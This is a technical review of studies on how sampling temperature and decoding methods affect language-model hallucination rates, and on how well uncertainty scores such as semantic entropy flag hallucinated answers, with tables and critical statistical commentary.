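HalluHard, the benchmark that checks whether cited sources exist and support a model's claims, includes a small temperature test. Fan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at two temperatures and the reasoning version of GLM 4.7 at three. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, T = 0 | Claude Opus 4.5, T = 1 | GLM 4.7, T = 0 | GLM 4.7, T = 0.6 | GLM 4.7, T = 1 |
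|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 46.1 | 67.7 | 64.6 | 69.4 |
| Research | 84.0 | 82.2 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 84.7 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 25.2 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 57.5 |
| Mean | 60.0 | 59.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.5 |

The mean changed by 0.4 points for both models, in opposite directions. By comparison, web search cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in half. The largest difference in the table is for GLM 4.7 on legal cases, where the rate first fell by 3 points and then rose by 5. These changes could well be due to chance, because each legal percentage comes from at most 1,500 claims. The margin of error would be about 2.4 points even if the claims were independent, which they are not, because up to 15 of them come from the same conversation.

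This study usefully complements Roig's because the answers are long, the questions are open-ended and one of the models is a fairly recent commercial one. But it covers only two models, and their hallucination rates in two of the four subjects are so high that they could not have risen much further.

Fan and colleagues cite a study by Omar and colleagues (2025) that used clinical prompts to test whether models repeat and elaborate on false medical information. It found that a temperature of 0 did not significantly reduce hallucinations. Medical Economics (2025) reports that models repeated and elaborated on the false information in up to 83% of simulated cases without safeguards, and that a cautionary prompt lowered the rate. The small effect of temperature is plausible because, when false information is already in the prompt, the most probable continuation may well repeat it, and greedy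 search would then produce that continuation every time.

Kabakuş (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, also found that temperature had a minor effect on accuracy compared with the choice of prompt, which had a significant effect for all three small models tested (Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini). The models answered the TruthfulQA questions with no examples, with a few examples, and with an instruction to admit when they did not know.

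However, Kabakuş measured accuracy by how closely the answers matched reference answers in wording or meaning. Even the best type of prompt averaged only 0.19 out of 1 on word overlap. Like ROUGE-L, such a score can be low for correct answers and high for false ones, so the test could have missed an effect of temperature on hallucination.

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze, 2024), an older and broader study, found something similar for problem solving. Renze tested nine models on a multiple-choice exam at temperatures from 0 to 1.6, using five styles of prompt. Between 0 and 1, temperature had no statistically significant effect on their scores. This is only indirect evidence about hallucination, because a model choosing from a few possible answers can't invent a date or reference in the answer itself.

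### Why temperature often changes so little

One likely reason is that a model assigns high probability to many false answers, so it keeps giving them even when it samples. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) studied such high-certainty hallucinations in a Mistral and a Qwen model by generating ten new answers to each question. At temperatures up to 0.5, more than 82% of the new answers repeated the false name or other entity from the original answer. At 0.7, 68% of Mistral's and 72% of Qwen's did, and fewer than 7.1% of the new answers were correct.

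At a temperature of 0.7, about one in five of Qwen's new answers was neither the original error nor the correct answer. At a temperature of 1, the models repeated the original error less often, but according to the paper, the text became incoherent and no more accurate.

These percentages would be lower for hallucinations in general, because the paper includes only errors about which the models were confident. The same reasoning applies to correct answers. Suppose a model's top answer has a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative has 0.05. The top answer appears every time at temperature 0, in 98.5% of answers at 0.7, and in 95% at 1. Sampling at 0.7 instead of 0 therefore changes only 1.5% of answers, adding errors if the top answer is right and removing them if it is wrong.

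When the probabilities are closer together, temperature changes more of the individual answers. The hallucination rate may still hardly change, because sampling can correct about as many answers as it makes wrong, as in the earlier 100-question example. The average rates in these studies can't distinguish between the two explanations for a flat hallucination rate.

### Cases where temperature seemed to matter

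In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe molecules from only their structure in a standard text notation. As they raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, hallucination scores rose and the descriptions became less consistent with reference descriptions. The paper shows this trend in a graph but doesn't give the values.

The result may differ from the others because of the task. A general-purpose model probably knows little about most of these molecules, so its probabilities may be spread over many possible descriptions, and a higher temperature would then change much of the text. But the result is hard to interpret because of how Yuan and colleagues measured hallucination. The reference descriptions came from MolT5, another language model, so they could contain errors. A second model then estimated how consistent each new description was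 with the reference, and more random text could differ from the reference without being less true.

The scores were also already very poor at a temperature of 0.6, where six of the seven models in the study had an average consistency between 7% and 14%. The temperature test therefore shows poor descriptions getting somewhat worse, which may not be a good guide to how temperature affects tasks that models usually do well.

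The descriptions were meant to help a model predict properties such as toxicity. Prediction quality changed by less than 3% across temperatures and showed no clear trend, even though the hallucination scores did.

Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, got mixed results when they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano adapt 25 synthetic résumés to job advertisements designed to encourage fabrication. They ran the model both without safeguards and with a prompt that listed what not to change, plus further checks that rejected or reversed some errors. The table shows the average number of hallucinations that automatic detectors found per résumé, and the total number of anachronisms, such as a technology that did not exist when the person held the job.

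| Temperature | Per résumé, no safeguards | Per résumé, all safeguards | Anachronisms, no safeguards | Anachronisms, all safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 8 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 8 | 4 |

Without safeguards, the rate fell by about a quarter between temperatures 0 and 1. Most of the decrease was in one type of error, in which the model added cloud computing services that the person had never used. The job advertisements mentioned such services, so the most probable rewrite may often have included them. Indukuri and Agrawal are rightly cautious about the trend, because the number of errors varied greatly between résumés. The 95% confidence interval at temperature 0 is about 1 to 4 errors per résumé, which easily includes the results at all the other temperatures.

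With safeguards, the rate doubled, mainly because of the anachronisms. In one case, the model obeyed the instruction about dates at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it claimed that a bank analyst had used vector databases for semantic search between 2017 and 2019. Indukuri and Agrawal suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably when its output is more random.

This is plausible because an instruction makes forbidden words less probable. Greedy search then picks one only if it is still the most probable choice, while sampling will occasionally pick one even when it isn't. But the evidence is very weak, since the number of anachronisms rose only from one to four in 25 résumés.

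### More varied answers without more errors

Temperature can clearly affect uncertainty while barely affecting accuracy. *Temperature-Induced Uncertainty in Fixed-Context Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a student paper from Old Dominion University, studied a system that answers questions using passages from a machine-learning textbook. Such systems normally search for relevant passages each time, but here the passages for each question stayed the same. Only the temperature changed, so any variation in the answers to a question had to come from the decoding.

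The experiment used nine questions and five temperatures from 0 to 1, with 30 answers per question at each temperature, for a total of 1,350 answers. To measure decoding-induced uncertainty, the students converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the spread among answers to the same question. The spread increased with temperature. It appeared at the lowest temperatures and grew largest for the hard questions, and stayed fairly small for the easy ones.

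A language model then scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the averages were 0.996 for correctness and 0.998 for agreement with the passages. So the answers varied more at higher temperatures, but nearly all were still correct.

The experiment could not have shown much of an effect of temperature on correctness, however, because the questions were too easy for the system when it had the right passages. The 1,350 answers lost only about 5.5 points in total. Even if all of them were lost by the 270 answers at a single temperature, the average there would still be 0.98. Harder questions, or passages that did not contain the answer, might have given a different result. The experiment also used only nine questions, and collecting 30 answers to each at every temperature does not make up for that.

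### Limited evidence on the newest commercial models

Most of these experiments used open-weight or older commercial models, partly because outside researchers cannot vary the temperature of some newer ones. Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 at two temperatures, but they used the default for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 because they could not change it. Anthropic no longer lets users set the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7.

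Google let users change the temperature of its Gemini 3 models but strongly recommended leaving it at 1. Fan and colleagues note Google's warning that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. This fits the evidence from open-weight reasoning models, so someone who lowers the temperature to get more reliable facts may make a reasoning model less reliable in other ways.

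These restrictions also affect comparisons between companies. In HalluHard's main results, the Claude models ran at temperature 0 and the Gemini models at 1. The difference probably matters little, since temperature had only a small effect for Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 4.7, but HalluHard includes no temperature test of a Gemini model.

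## Experiments on how decoding changes uncertainty scores

Decoding can change uncertainty on its own, since raising the temperature can make answers much more varied without making them much less accurate. Whether decoding also makes uncertainty scores better at picking out bad answers depends on the kind of score. When the score comes from the token probabilities of a single answer, greedy search and ordinary sampling give similar results, and methods that rewrite the probabilities often do worse. Scores that compare several answers need a decoding method that produces different answers, but experiments differ on how much randomness is best.

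### Nine deterministic methods

Hashimoto and colleagues tested nine deterministic decoding methods on four tasks: trivia questions, one-sentence news summaries, translation from German to English, and programming. They scored each output by its sequence probability (MSP) and mean token entropy (MTE). They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), multiplied by 100, to check how well each score ranked the outputs by quality. They used seven quality measures across the four tasks.

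Contrastive search did best on average. It takes the *k* most probable tokens and penalizes those that are too similar to a token already in the text, picking the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(v \mid y_{<t}, x) \; - \; \alpha \max_{j<t} s(v, j)$$

where $s(v, j)$ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of $v$ and of the earlier token $j$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a token with a probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9 gets −0.06, while a token with a probability of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.3 gets 0.06, so contrastive search picks the less probable one. It leaves the model's probabilities as they were. Any effect on the uncertainty score therefore comes from the different text.

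The table gives the average PRR of MSP for five models. The last two averages leave out summaries.

| Model | Greedy | Contrastive search | Beam | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 30.45 | 31.43 | 26.53 | 30.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, RLHF version | 23.60 | 24.01 | 13.96 | 19.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.90 | 27.27 | 25.82 | 26.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.07 | 42.72 | 39.66 | 41.89 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30.22 | 41.05 | 35.19 | 34.42 |

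Contrastive search beat greedy search on all five, but by less than one point on four of them. It also had an advantage because Hashimoto and colleagues chose the best of three values of $\alpha$ for each task and quality measure, while greedy search has no setting to tune.

The programming test makes the averages less reliable, because it has only 164 problems and its results are very noisy. For Llama 3, contrastive search's lead shrinks to about 0.1 points without it. For Llama 2 13B, programming accounts for about 7 of the 11 points. On a sixth model, Llama 2 7B Chat, the individual results average 24.6 for greedy search and 24.5 for contrastive search. (The averages printed in the paper for this model don't match its individual results.)

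Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that repetition makes models overconfident and that contrastive search helps by avoiding it. Contrastive search did reduce repetition overall. But when Llama 3 answered trivia questions, the PRR fell from 20.80 to 16.89 even though repetition also fell, so reduced repetition can't be the whole explanation.

On average, beam search did worse than greedy search on every model except Llama 2 13B, but the results varied widely between tasks. With beam search, Llama 3's PRR fell from 82.27 to 48.11 on one measure of translation quality but rose from 15.23 to 38.32 on one measure of summary quality.

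Some of the other methods change both the text and the numbers used to compute the score. On trivia questions with Zephyr, the average MSP was about 16 under greedy search and 1,471 under diverse beam search, which penalizes partial answers for resembling each other. Under SLED, a method meant to improve factuality, the average for Llama 2 7B was −1,721, although a negative log-probability can't be below zero. These numbers evidently include the methods' adjustments, so they no longer measure the answer's probability under the model. The scores might work better if the software recorded the probabilities before the adjustments.

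The PRR values for trivia questions may be too high for all the methods, because Hashimoto and colleagues measured answer quality there with ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L tends to fall as answers get longer, while MSP tends to rise, so a score that only reflected answer length could look useful.

### Lower entropy without a better ranking

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) shows why a lower uncertainty score is not necessarily more informative. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can compute next-token predictions from an earlier layer as well as the last. At each step, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. It then favors tokens whose logits rose between the two layers, which is meant to bring out factual knowledge.

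When Llama 2 7B Chat answered trivia questions with DoLa, its mean token entropy fell from 0.13 to 0.05, so it appeared more than twice as sure of its answers. The answers were about as good as before, with an average ROUGE-L of 11.6 out of 100, compared with 11.4 under greedy search. Bad answers were also no easier to find, since the PRR of the entropy hardly changed, going from 49.13 to 49.23, and the PRR of the sequence probability fell slightly, from 62.97 to 61.15.

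This is possible because the PRR depends only on the order of the scores. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives an even simpler example with multiple-choice questions. It varied the temperature in the softmax that turns the answer options' logits into probabilities. The model's choices and accuracy stayed the same, but perplexity changed a great deal. At a low temperature, the model looked very confident but made just as many mistakes. Conformal prediction was more stable. This method uses questions with known answers to set a cutoff, then returns a set of options that should contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. A larger set means more uncertainty.

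Uncertainty scores can also become better at identifying which outputs to reject while the outputs themselves get worse. Hashimoto and colleagues tried contrastive decoding with Llama 2 7B, using a much smaller model for the comparison. The average translation score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 17.4 to 12.0, while the PRR of MSP on the same measure rose from 38.7 to 49.3. This benefit depended on the pair of models. With Llama 3, contrastive decoding lowered the PRR from 59.6 to −9.0.

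### The effect of preference training

Developers usually train a chat model first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's choices between pairs of answers (preference training). Preference training uses these choices either through a separate reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).

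Hashimoto and colleagues found that the best decoding method for uncertainty could change between training stages. In a version of Llama 3 8B with only supervised fine-tuning, beam search had a higher PRR in more cases than it did after RLHF. They suggest that RLHF makes the token probabilities overconfident, so beam search can find low-quality answers with low uncertainty scores.

Preference training did not generally make the scores worse. After RLHF, the PRR tended to fall on trivia questions and rise on translation. It improved in fewer cases after DPO, which Hashimoto and colleagues attribute to DPO's tendency to push probability toward the single most likely token. But the DPO model came from a different project than the other two, so other differences in training could also explain the result.

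The fall in PRR on trivia questions is hard to interpret because the average ROUGE-L under greedy search also fell, from 53.0 before RLHF to 5.8 after it. The answers had probably become much longer, since the model is very unlikely to have forgotten nearly everything it knew. PRR may therefore have fallen partly because ROUGE-L no longer worked as a measure of answer quality.

### Random sampling with single-answer scores

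In a small additional test, Hashimoto and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B Chat on trivia, translation and programming tasks. They compared greedy search with temperature sampling at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and with top-p sampling at 0.9.

| Decoding method | Average PRR of MSP | Average PRR of MTE |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 31.24 | 22.72 |
| Temperature sampling | 30.76 | 22.48 |
| Top-p sampling | 30.98 | 23.21 |

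The differences are tiny, so random sampling seems to neither help nor hurt much when the score is computed from the token probabilities of one answer. The test does not cover scores such as semantic entropy, which need several answers to the same question.

### Uncertainty from repeated answers

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, did study scores of this kind. They try to separate three sources of uncertainty by varying one thing at a time and computing the semantic entropy of the resulting answers:

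- For input ambiguity, another model writes five paraphrases of the question, and the model under test answers each with greedy search.
- For knowledge gaps, five versions of the model answer the same question with greedy search. The versions differ only in the random seed that the researchers used in a short round of extra training.
- For decoding randomness, one model answers the same question five times with the same decoding method.

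The formula for decoding randomness is

$$U_{\text{dec}} = -\sum_{c} q_c \ln q_c, \qquad q_c = \frac{P_c}{\sum_{k} P_k}$$

where $P_c$ is the total probability of the sampled answers in group $c$, which all mean the same thing, and $q_c$ is this total after rescaling. If the five answers form two groups with total probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and $U_{\text{dec}}$ is 0.56.

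In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to name the actor who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*. Greedy search always produced the right answer, John Astin, but sampling sometimes produced Ted Cassidy.

Despite its name, this score reflects the model's own uncertainty as well as the effect of decoding. For example, a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.99 will nearly always repeat it, even under sampling. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the sources of uncertainty overlap, since an ambiguous question can also make sampled answers more varied.

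The table gives the AUROC of each score on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

| Score | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input ambiguity | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |
| Knowledge gaps | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Decoding randomness | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |

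On TriviaQA, decoding randomness was the best predictor of errors for the smaller model, and sensitivity to paraphrasing was the best for the larger one. The two models come from different families, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone, and there was no steady trend with size within the Gemma 3 family. The score for knowledge gaps was no better than guessing. This may be a weakness of the test, since five versions of a model with nearly the same training will often give the same wrong answer.

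None of the scores worked well on math problems. The value of 0.383 means Gemma's answers tended to vary more when it was right than when it was wrong. The labels could be partly responsible. The paper describes a ROUGE-L cutoff in one place and an entailment test in another, and both suit short answers better than worked solutions.

Combining two of the scores was more informative. Taparia and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA questions into nine groups by whether input ambiguity and decoding randomness were each low, moderate or high. The failure rate, or the share of wrong answers, was 0.83 when both scores were high and still 0.17 when both were low.

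### Why repeated greedy search reveals nothing

Taparia and colleagues also calculated decoding randomness separately for five decoding methods. The AUROC was much higher with top-k, top-p and temperature sampling than with greedy search or beam search. They conclude that deterministic methods can hide a model's uncertainty by restricting generation to a single path.

Greedy search does poorly because it gives five identical answers, which always make $U_{\text{dec}}$ zero, so the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The same is true of beam search if it returns only its top answer. The poor result doesn't show that greedy answers are less accurate. Their token probabilities can also still indicate uncertainty. In the test by Hashimoto and colleagues, these ranked outputs about as well as the token probabilities of sampled answers did.

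Beam search can work well for estimating uncertainty if it returns all of its candidates. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) used these candidates instead of random samples to compute scores that measure agreement between answers. On six sets of short-answer questions, this gave better uncertainty scores than sampling, and the scores varied less from run to run.

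Fadeeva and colleagues explain that sampling produces many duplicates when one answer is much more probable than the rest. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. The entropy is 0.39, but ten samples have a 35% chance of all being the same, which would give an estimate of zero. Beam search with a width of 3 could find all three answers and their probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that beam search has a smaller error than sampling once its candidates cover enough of the total probability. Long answers are less likely to meet this condition because the probability is spread over far more possible texts.

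In practice, a model's sampled answers often all mean the same thing even when it hallucinates, which is a serious problem for semantic entropy. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 for most of their tests. Among the questions on which the model hallucinated, the share where all the samples meant the same thing ranged from 39% for a set of ambiguous questions to 99% for summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero in all of these cases, but a score based on token probabilities still tended to be higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets.

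### Answering with one method and measuring with another

The decoding method that gives the best answer may not give the best uncertainty score, and many detectors use a separate method for each, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their tests of semantic entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) suggests using a higher temperature to measure uncertainty and a low one to generate the answer that the user sees.

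The main advantage is that the user's answer doesn't have to become more random. The drawback is extra computation, because a detector that draws ten samples generates ten extra answers.

Semantic entropy also applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. If 60% of the samples say A and 40% say B, the entropy is 0.67 whether the user sees A or B, although the model gives A a higher probability. Some detectors avoid this by comparing the answer shown to the user with the samples. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of one such detector, SelfCheckGPT, that generates an answer with greedy search and measures its average similarity to sampled answers.

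Pawar and colleagues tested another, CoCoA, which also takes the probability of the user's answer into account:

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}} = u(y^*) \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - s(y^*, y^{(i)})\right]$$

Here $u(y^*)$ is the negative log-probability of the user's answer and $s$ is its similarity in meaning to each of the $N$ samples. If identical meanings have a similarity of 1 and different meanings have 0, the second factor is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. This factor is zero when every sample agrees with the answer, so the approach can't detect a falsehood that the model always repeats.

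A detector can also use a decoding procedure designed solely to measure uncertainty. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) challenge an existing answer during decoding and record how strongly the model resists producing an alternative. They then train a classifier to turn these records into an uncertainty score. They report better detection than existing methods, with much less computation.

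### How random the samples should be

Some tests suggest that raising the temperature helps detectors that need varied answers, but only up to a point. When *Generating with Confidence* (2023) lowered the temperature to 0.5, from 1 for most of its models, its sampling-based scores estimated uncertainty less well. The paper on semantic volume varied the temperature from 0.25 to 2 on 3,000 questions about images, and most of the existing detectors it tested did best near 1. However, Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5.

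The best temperature can differ between datasets within one study. Pawar and colleagues tested a group of classifiers that combine semantic entropy and token probabilities at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, the average AUROC rose from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, the set of ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.700 to 0.461 between the same two temperatures.

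Part of the reason may be that higher temperatures broke up more of the duplicates on HotpotQA, where the share of questions whose samples all meant the same thing fell from 89% to 79%. Many AmbigQA questions have several valid answers, so some variation between samples is harmless, and higher temperatures may add more of this harmless variation. Each dataset has only about 200 questions, and the 95% confidence intervals for these classifiers in the main results typically extend about 0.1 in each direction. The change on HotpotQA could therefore be due to chance, though the fall on AmbigQA is less likely to be.

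*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures whether the entropy of sampled completions falls steadily as a model works through a problem. Answers with a steady fall were more accurate than the others by 23.1, 16.6, 21.9 and 14.4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, respectively. The paper's explanation is that low temperatures hide uncertainty and high ones add noise, but the gap was largest at the lowest temperature. With 300 problems, each gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the results don't identify a best temperature.

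Where a decoding method adds randomness may matter more than how much it adds. Gao and colleagues put most of it in the words that give the answer. In "The capital of Brazil is Brasilia", only the last word matters, and a detector gains little from samples that phrase the rest differently. Their method makes words that closely resemble the question progressively less random, and reuses earlier computations when samples begin the same way.

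Across two models and four sets of questions, the average AUROC of seven detectors changed by between -0.5 and +1.3 points, while generation became about two to three times faster. The largest drop for a single detector was 5 points, for SelfCheckGPT with Mistral 7B on SQuAD, although the paper reports a maximum of 2.9%. With only 400 questions per set, many of the smaller changes are probably noise.

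In all of these tests, temperature affected the extra samples or completions a detector uses to compute its score. It can also affect the answers the detector judges. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on a model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They generated TriviaQA answers with Llama 3.1 8B at several temperatures and used equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers at each. All the detectors they compared worked better at higher temperatures.

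Binkowski and colleagues' best detector had an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.872 for answers generated at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.889 at a temperature of 1, without balancing the two groups. The AUROC also rose on four other datasets but fell on one, from 0.836 to 0.830. They suggest that hallucinations at high temperatures may be of a different kind. One possibility is that more of them come from unlucky sampling, and that such errors may be easier to detect than falsehoods the model has learned. If so, raising the temperature would improve detection partly by adding errors that would not occur with greedy search.

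## Studies of whether uncertainty predicts hallucinated answers

Some studies keep the decoding method fixed and test whether uncertain answers contain more hallucinations than confident ones. On average they do, but many uncertain answers are correct, and models sometimes give false answers with very high confidence.

### Image captions and table descriptions

In 2021, Xiao and Wang measured the link between uncertainty and hallucination in neural networks far smaller than today's language models. They had four models caption photographs and recorded the entropy at each token. They then checked by hand whether the verbs in about 400 captions per model suited the pictures. The table gives the percentage of verbs at each level of entropy that were unsuitable, or "action hallucinations" as Xiao and Wang call them.

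| Entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8–1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 1.6–2.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 2.4–3.2 | 12.9 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| 3.2–4.0 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Over 4.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 43.8 |

The error rate rose steeply with entropy in all four models, and invented objects followed the same pattern. But even at the highest entropy, most of the verbs were right. High entropy often came from an unusual or blurred picture. The BUTD model had an entropy of 4.80 when it correctly named a motorcycle covered in vines, and 5.29 when it apparently mistook candles for a cake. The groups with the highest entropy are probably small. For instance, 7 wrong verbs out of 16 would give the error rate of 43.8%.

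Xiao and Wang also trained several copies of each model to separate epistemic uncertainty (disagreement between the copies) from aleatoric uncertainty. Hallucination had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.36 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.13 to 0.30 with aleatoric uncertainty. These correlations look weak next to the table because a rare error can't correlate strongly with a score that is often high for correct words. Suppose a model writes 900 words with low entropy, of which 3% are wrong, and 100 words with high entropy, of which 30% are wrong. A high-entropy word is then ten times as likely to be wrong, but the correlation is only 0.35, and 27 of the 57 wrong words have low entropy.

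In a second test, a model wrote sentences about the contents of Wikipedia tables. Xiao and Wang ranked 7,700 sentences by their average uncertainty and compared the top, middle and bottom 5%.

| Uncertainty | Average entropy | Faithful to the table | Fluent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.83–3.74 | 41.3% | 46.0% | 10.2 |
| Medium | 0.83–0.89 | 78.9% | 87.3% | 31.5 |
| Low | 0.04–0.27 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 72.8 |

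This difference is very large, partly because it is between the two extremes. Fewer than half of the high-uncertainty sentences were fluent, so the model was often failing at the whole task rather than just getting a fact wrong. Current language models almost always write fluently, so their uncertainty may not separate good sentences from bad ones as clearly.

### Penalizing uncertainty during decoding

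If uncertain words are more often wrong, a decoding method could try to avoid them. Xiao and Wang tested this by changing how beam search scores its partial answers:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the uncertainty accumulated over the text and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary beam search. The table shows results for the BUTD captioning model. (The values of $\lambda$ are not comparable between the two types of uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty is numerically much smaller.)

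| Penalty on | λ | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 1 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

The penalty reduced hallucination but had considerable drawbacks. If the percentages are shares of the objects mentioned, the strongest epistemic penalty removed about 170 invented objects and about 670 real ones. The strongest aleatoric penalty was worse, because it made more than a quarter of the captions generic, such as a statement that there was no image to describe.

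For the table descriptions, a small epistemic penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, while the share of fluent ones fell from 92% to 83%. Doubling the penalty reduced faithfulness to 80% and fluency to 73%. Xiao and Wang rated only 100 sentences per setting, so the five-point gain in faithfulness could be due to chance.

In one example, the model using ordinary beam search wrote that Janet Gaynor had won an Academy Award for a performance "in janet gaynor". With the penalty, it avoided the error by leaving out the film, which made the sentence true but less informative.

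### Choosing the most certain of several replies

Another approach is to generate several complete replies and keep the most certain one. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, using four small models they had trained on FaithDial, the set of conversations based on Wikipedia passages. They ranked five replies to the same message by average log-probability per token and, separately, by agreement. A reply's agreement is the sum of the probabilities that it and each of the other replies entail each other.

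The table gives the percentage of faithful replies from the smallest model, GPT2-small, on FaithDial and two other sets of conversations. A trained classifier judged faithfulness.

| Decoding | FaithDial | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 66.0 | 43.2 | 12.1 |
| Beam search with Xiao and Wang's penalty | 65.0 | 43.7 | 13.2 |
| Nucleus sampling | 91.2 | 38.3 | 14.6 |
| Nucleus sampling, most probable of five | 97.6 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
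| Nucleus sampling, most agreement of five | 95.7 | 40.8 | 15.1 |

On FaithDial, choosing the most probable reply cut the share of unfaithful replies from 8.8% to 2.4%. Xiao and Wang's penalty, which had worked for captions, made almost no difference on this dialogue dataset.

The correlation between certainty and hallucination was weak here as well, at −0.17 to −0.27 for log-probability and −0.07 to −0.17 for agreement. Reranking can still work well because it only compares replies to the same message. When 91% of replies are faithful, five samples will nearly always include a faithful one, and reranking needs only a modest tendency to prefer it. On TopicalChat, where most candidates were unfaithful, more than 80% of the chosen replies were also unfaithful.

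These results also show no consistent advantage for mode-seeking decoding, which looks for the most probable text, over sampling. On FaithDial, beam search was much less faithful than nucleus sampling with GPT2-small but more faithful with T5-base (99.3% against 87.7%). Picking the most probable of a few random replies improved faithfulness on FaithDial in both models, but using beam search to look for the most probable reply did not always do so.

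### Semantic entropy

Most later work has focused on question answering, where a score for a whole answer is more useful than one for each token. Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning between sampled answers, with OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters. It predicted errors on TriviaQA better than ordinary entropy or a measure of shared wording did. It also did better than P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. Semantic entropy's advantage over the other scores grew with model size.

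Farquhar and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2024. They used six versions of Llama 2 Chat, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and simple math. The models answered in full sentences without a source text, and the researchers calculated entropy from ten samples per question. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, the mean AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). A classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

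The result was fairly stable, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only the hallucinations they call confabulations. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one. Their definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a misconception. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

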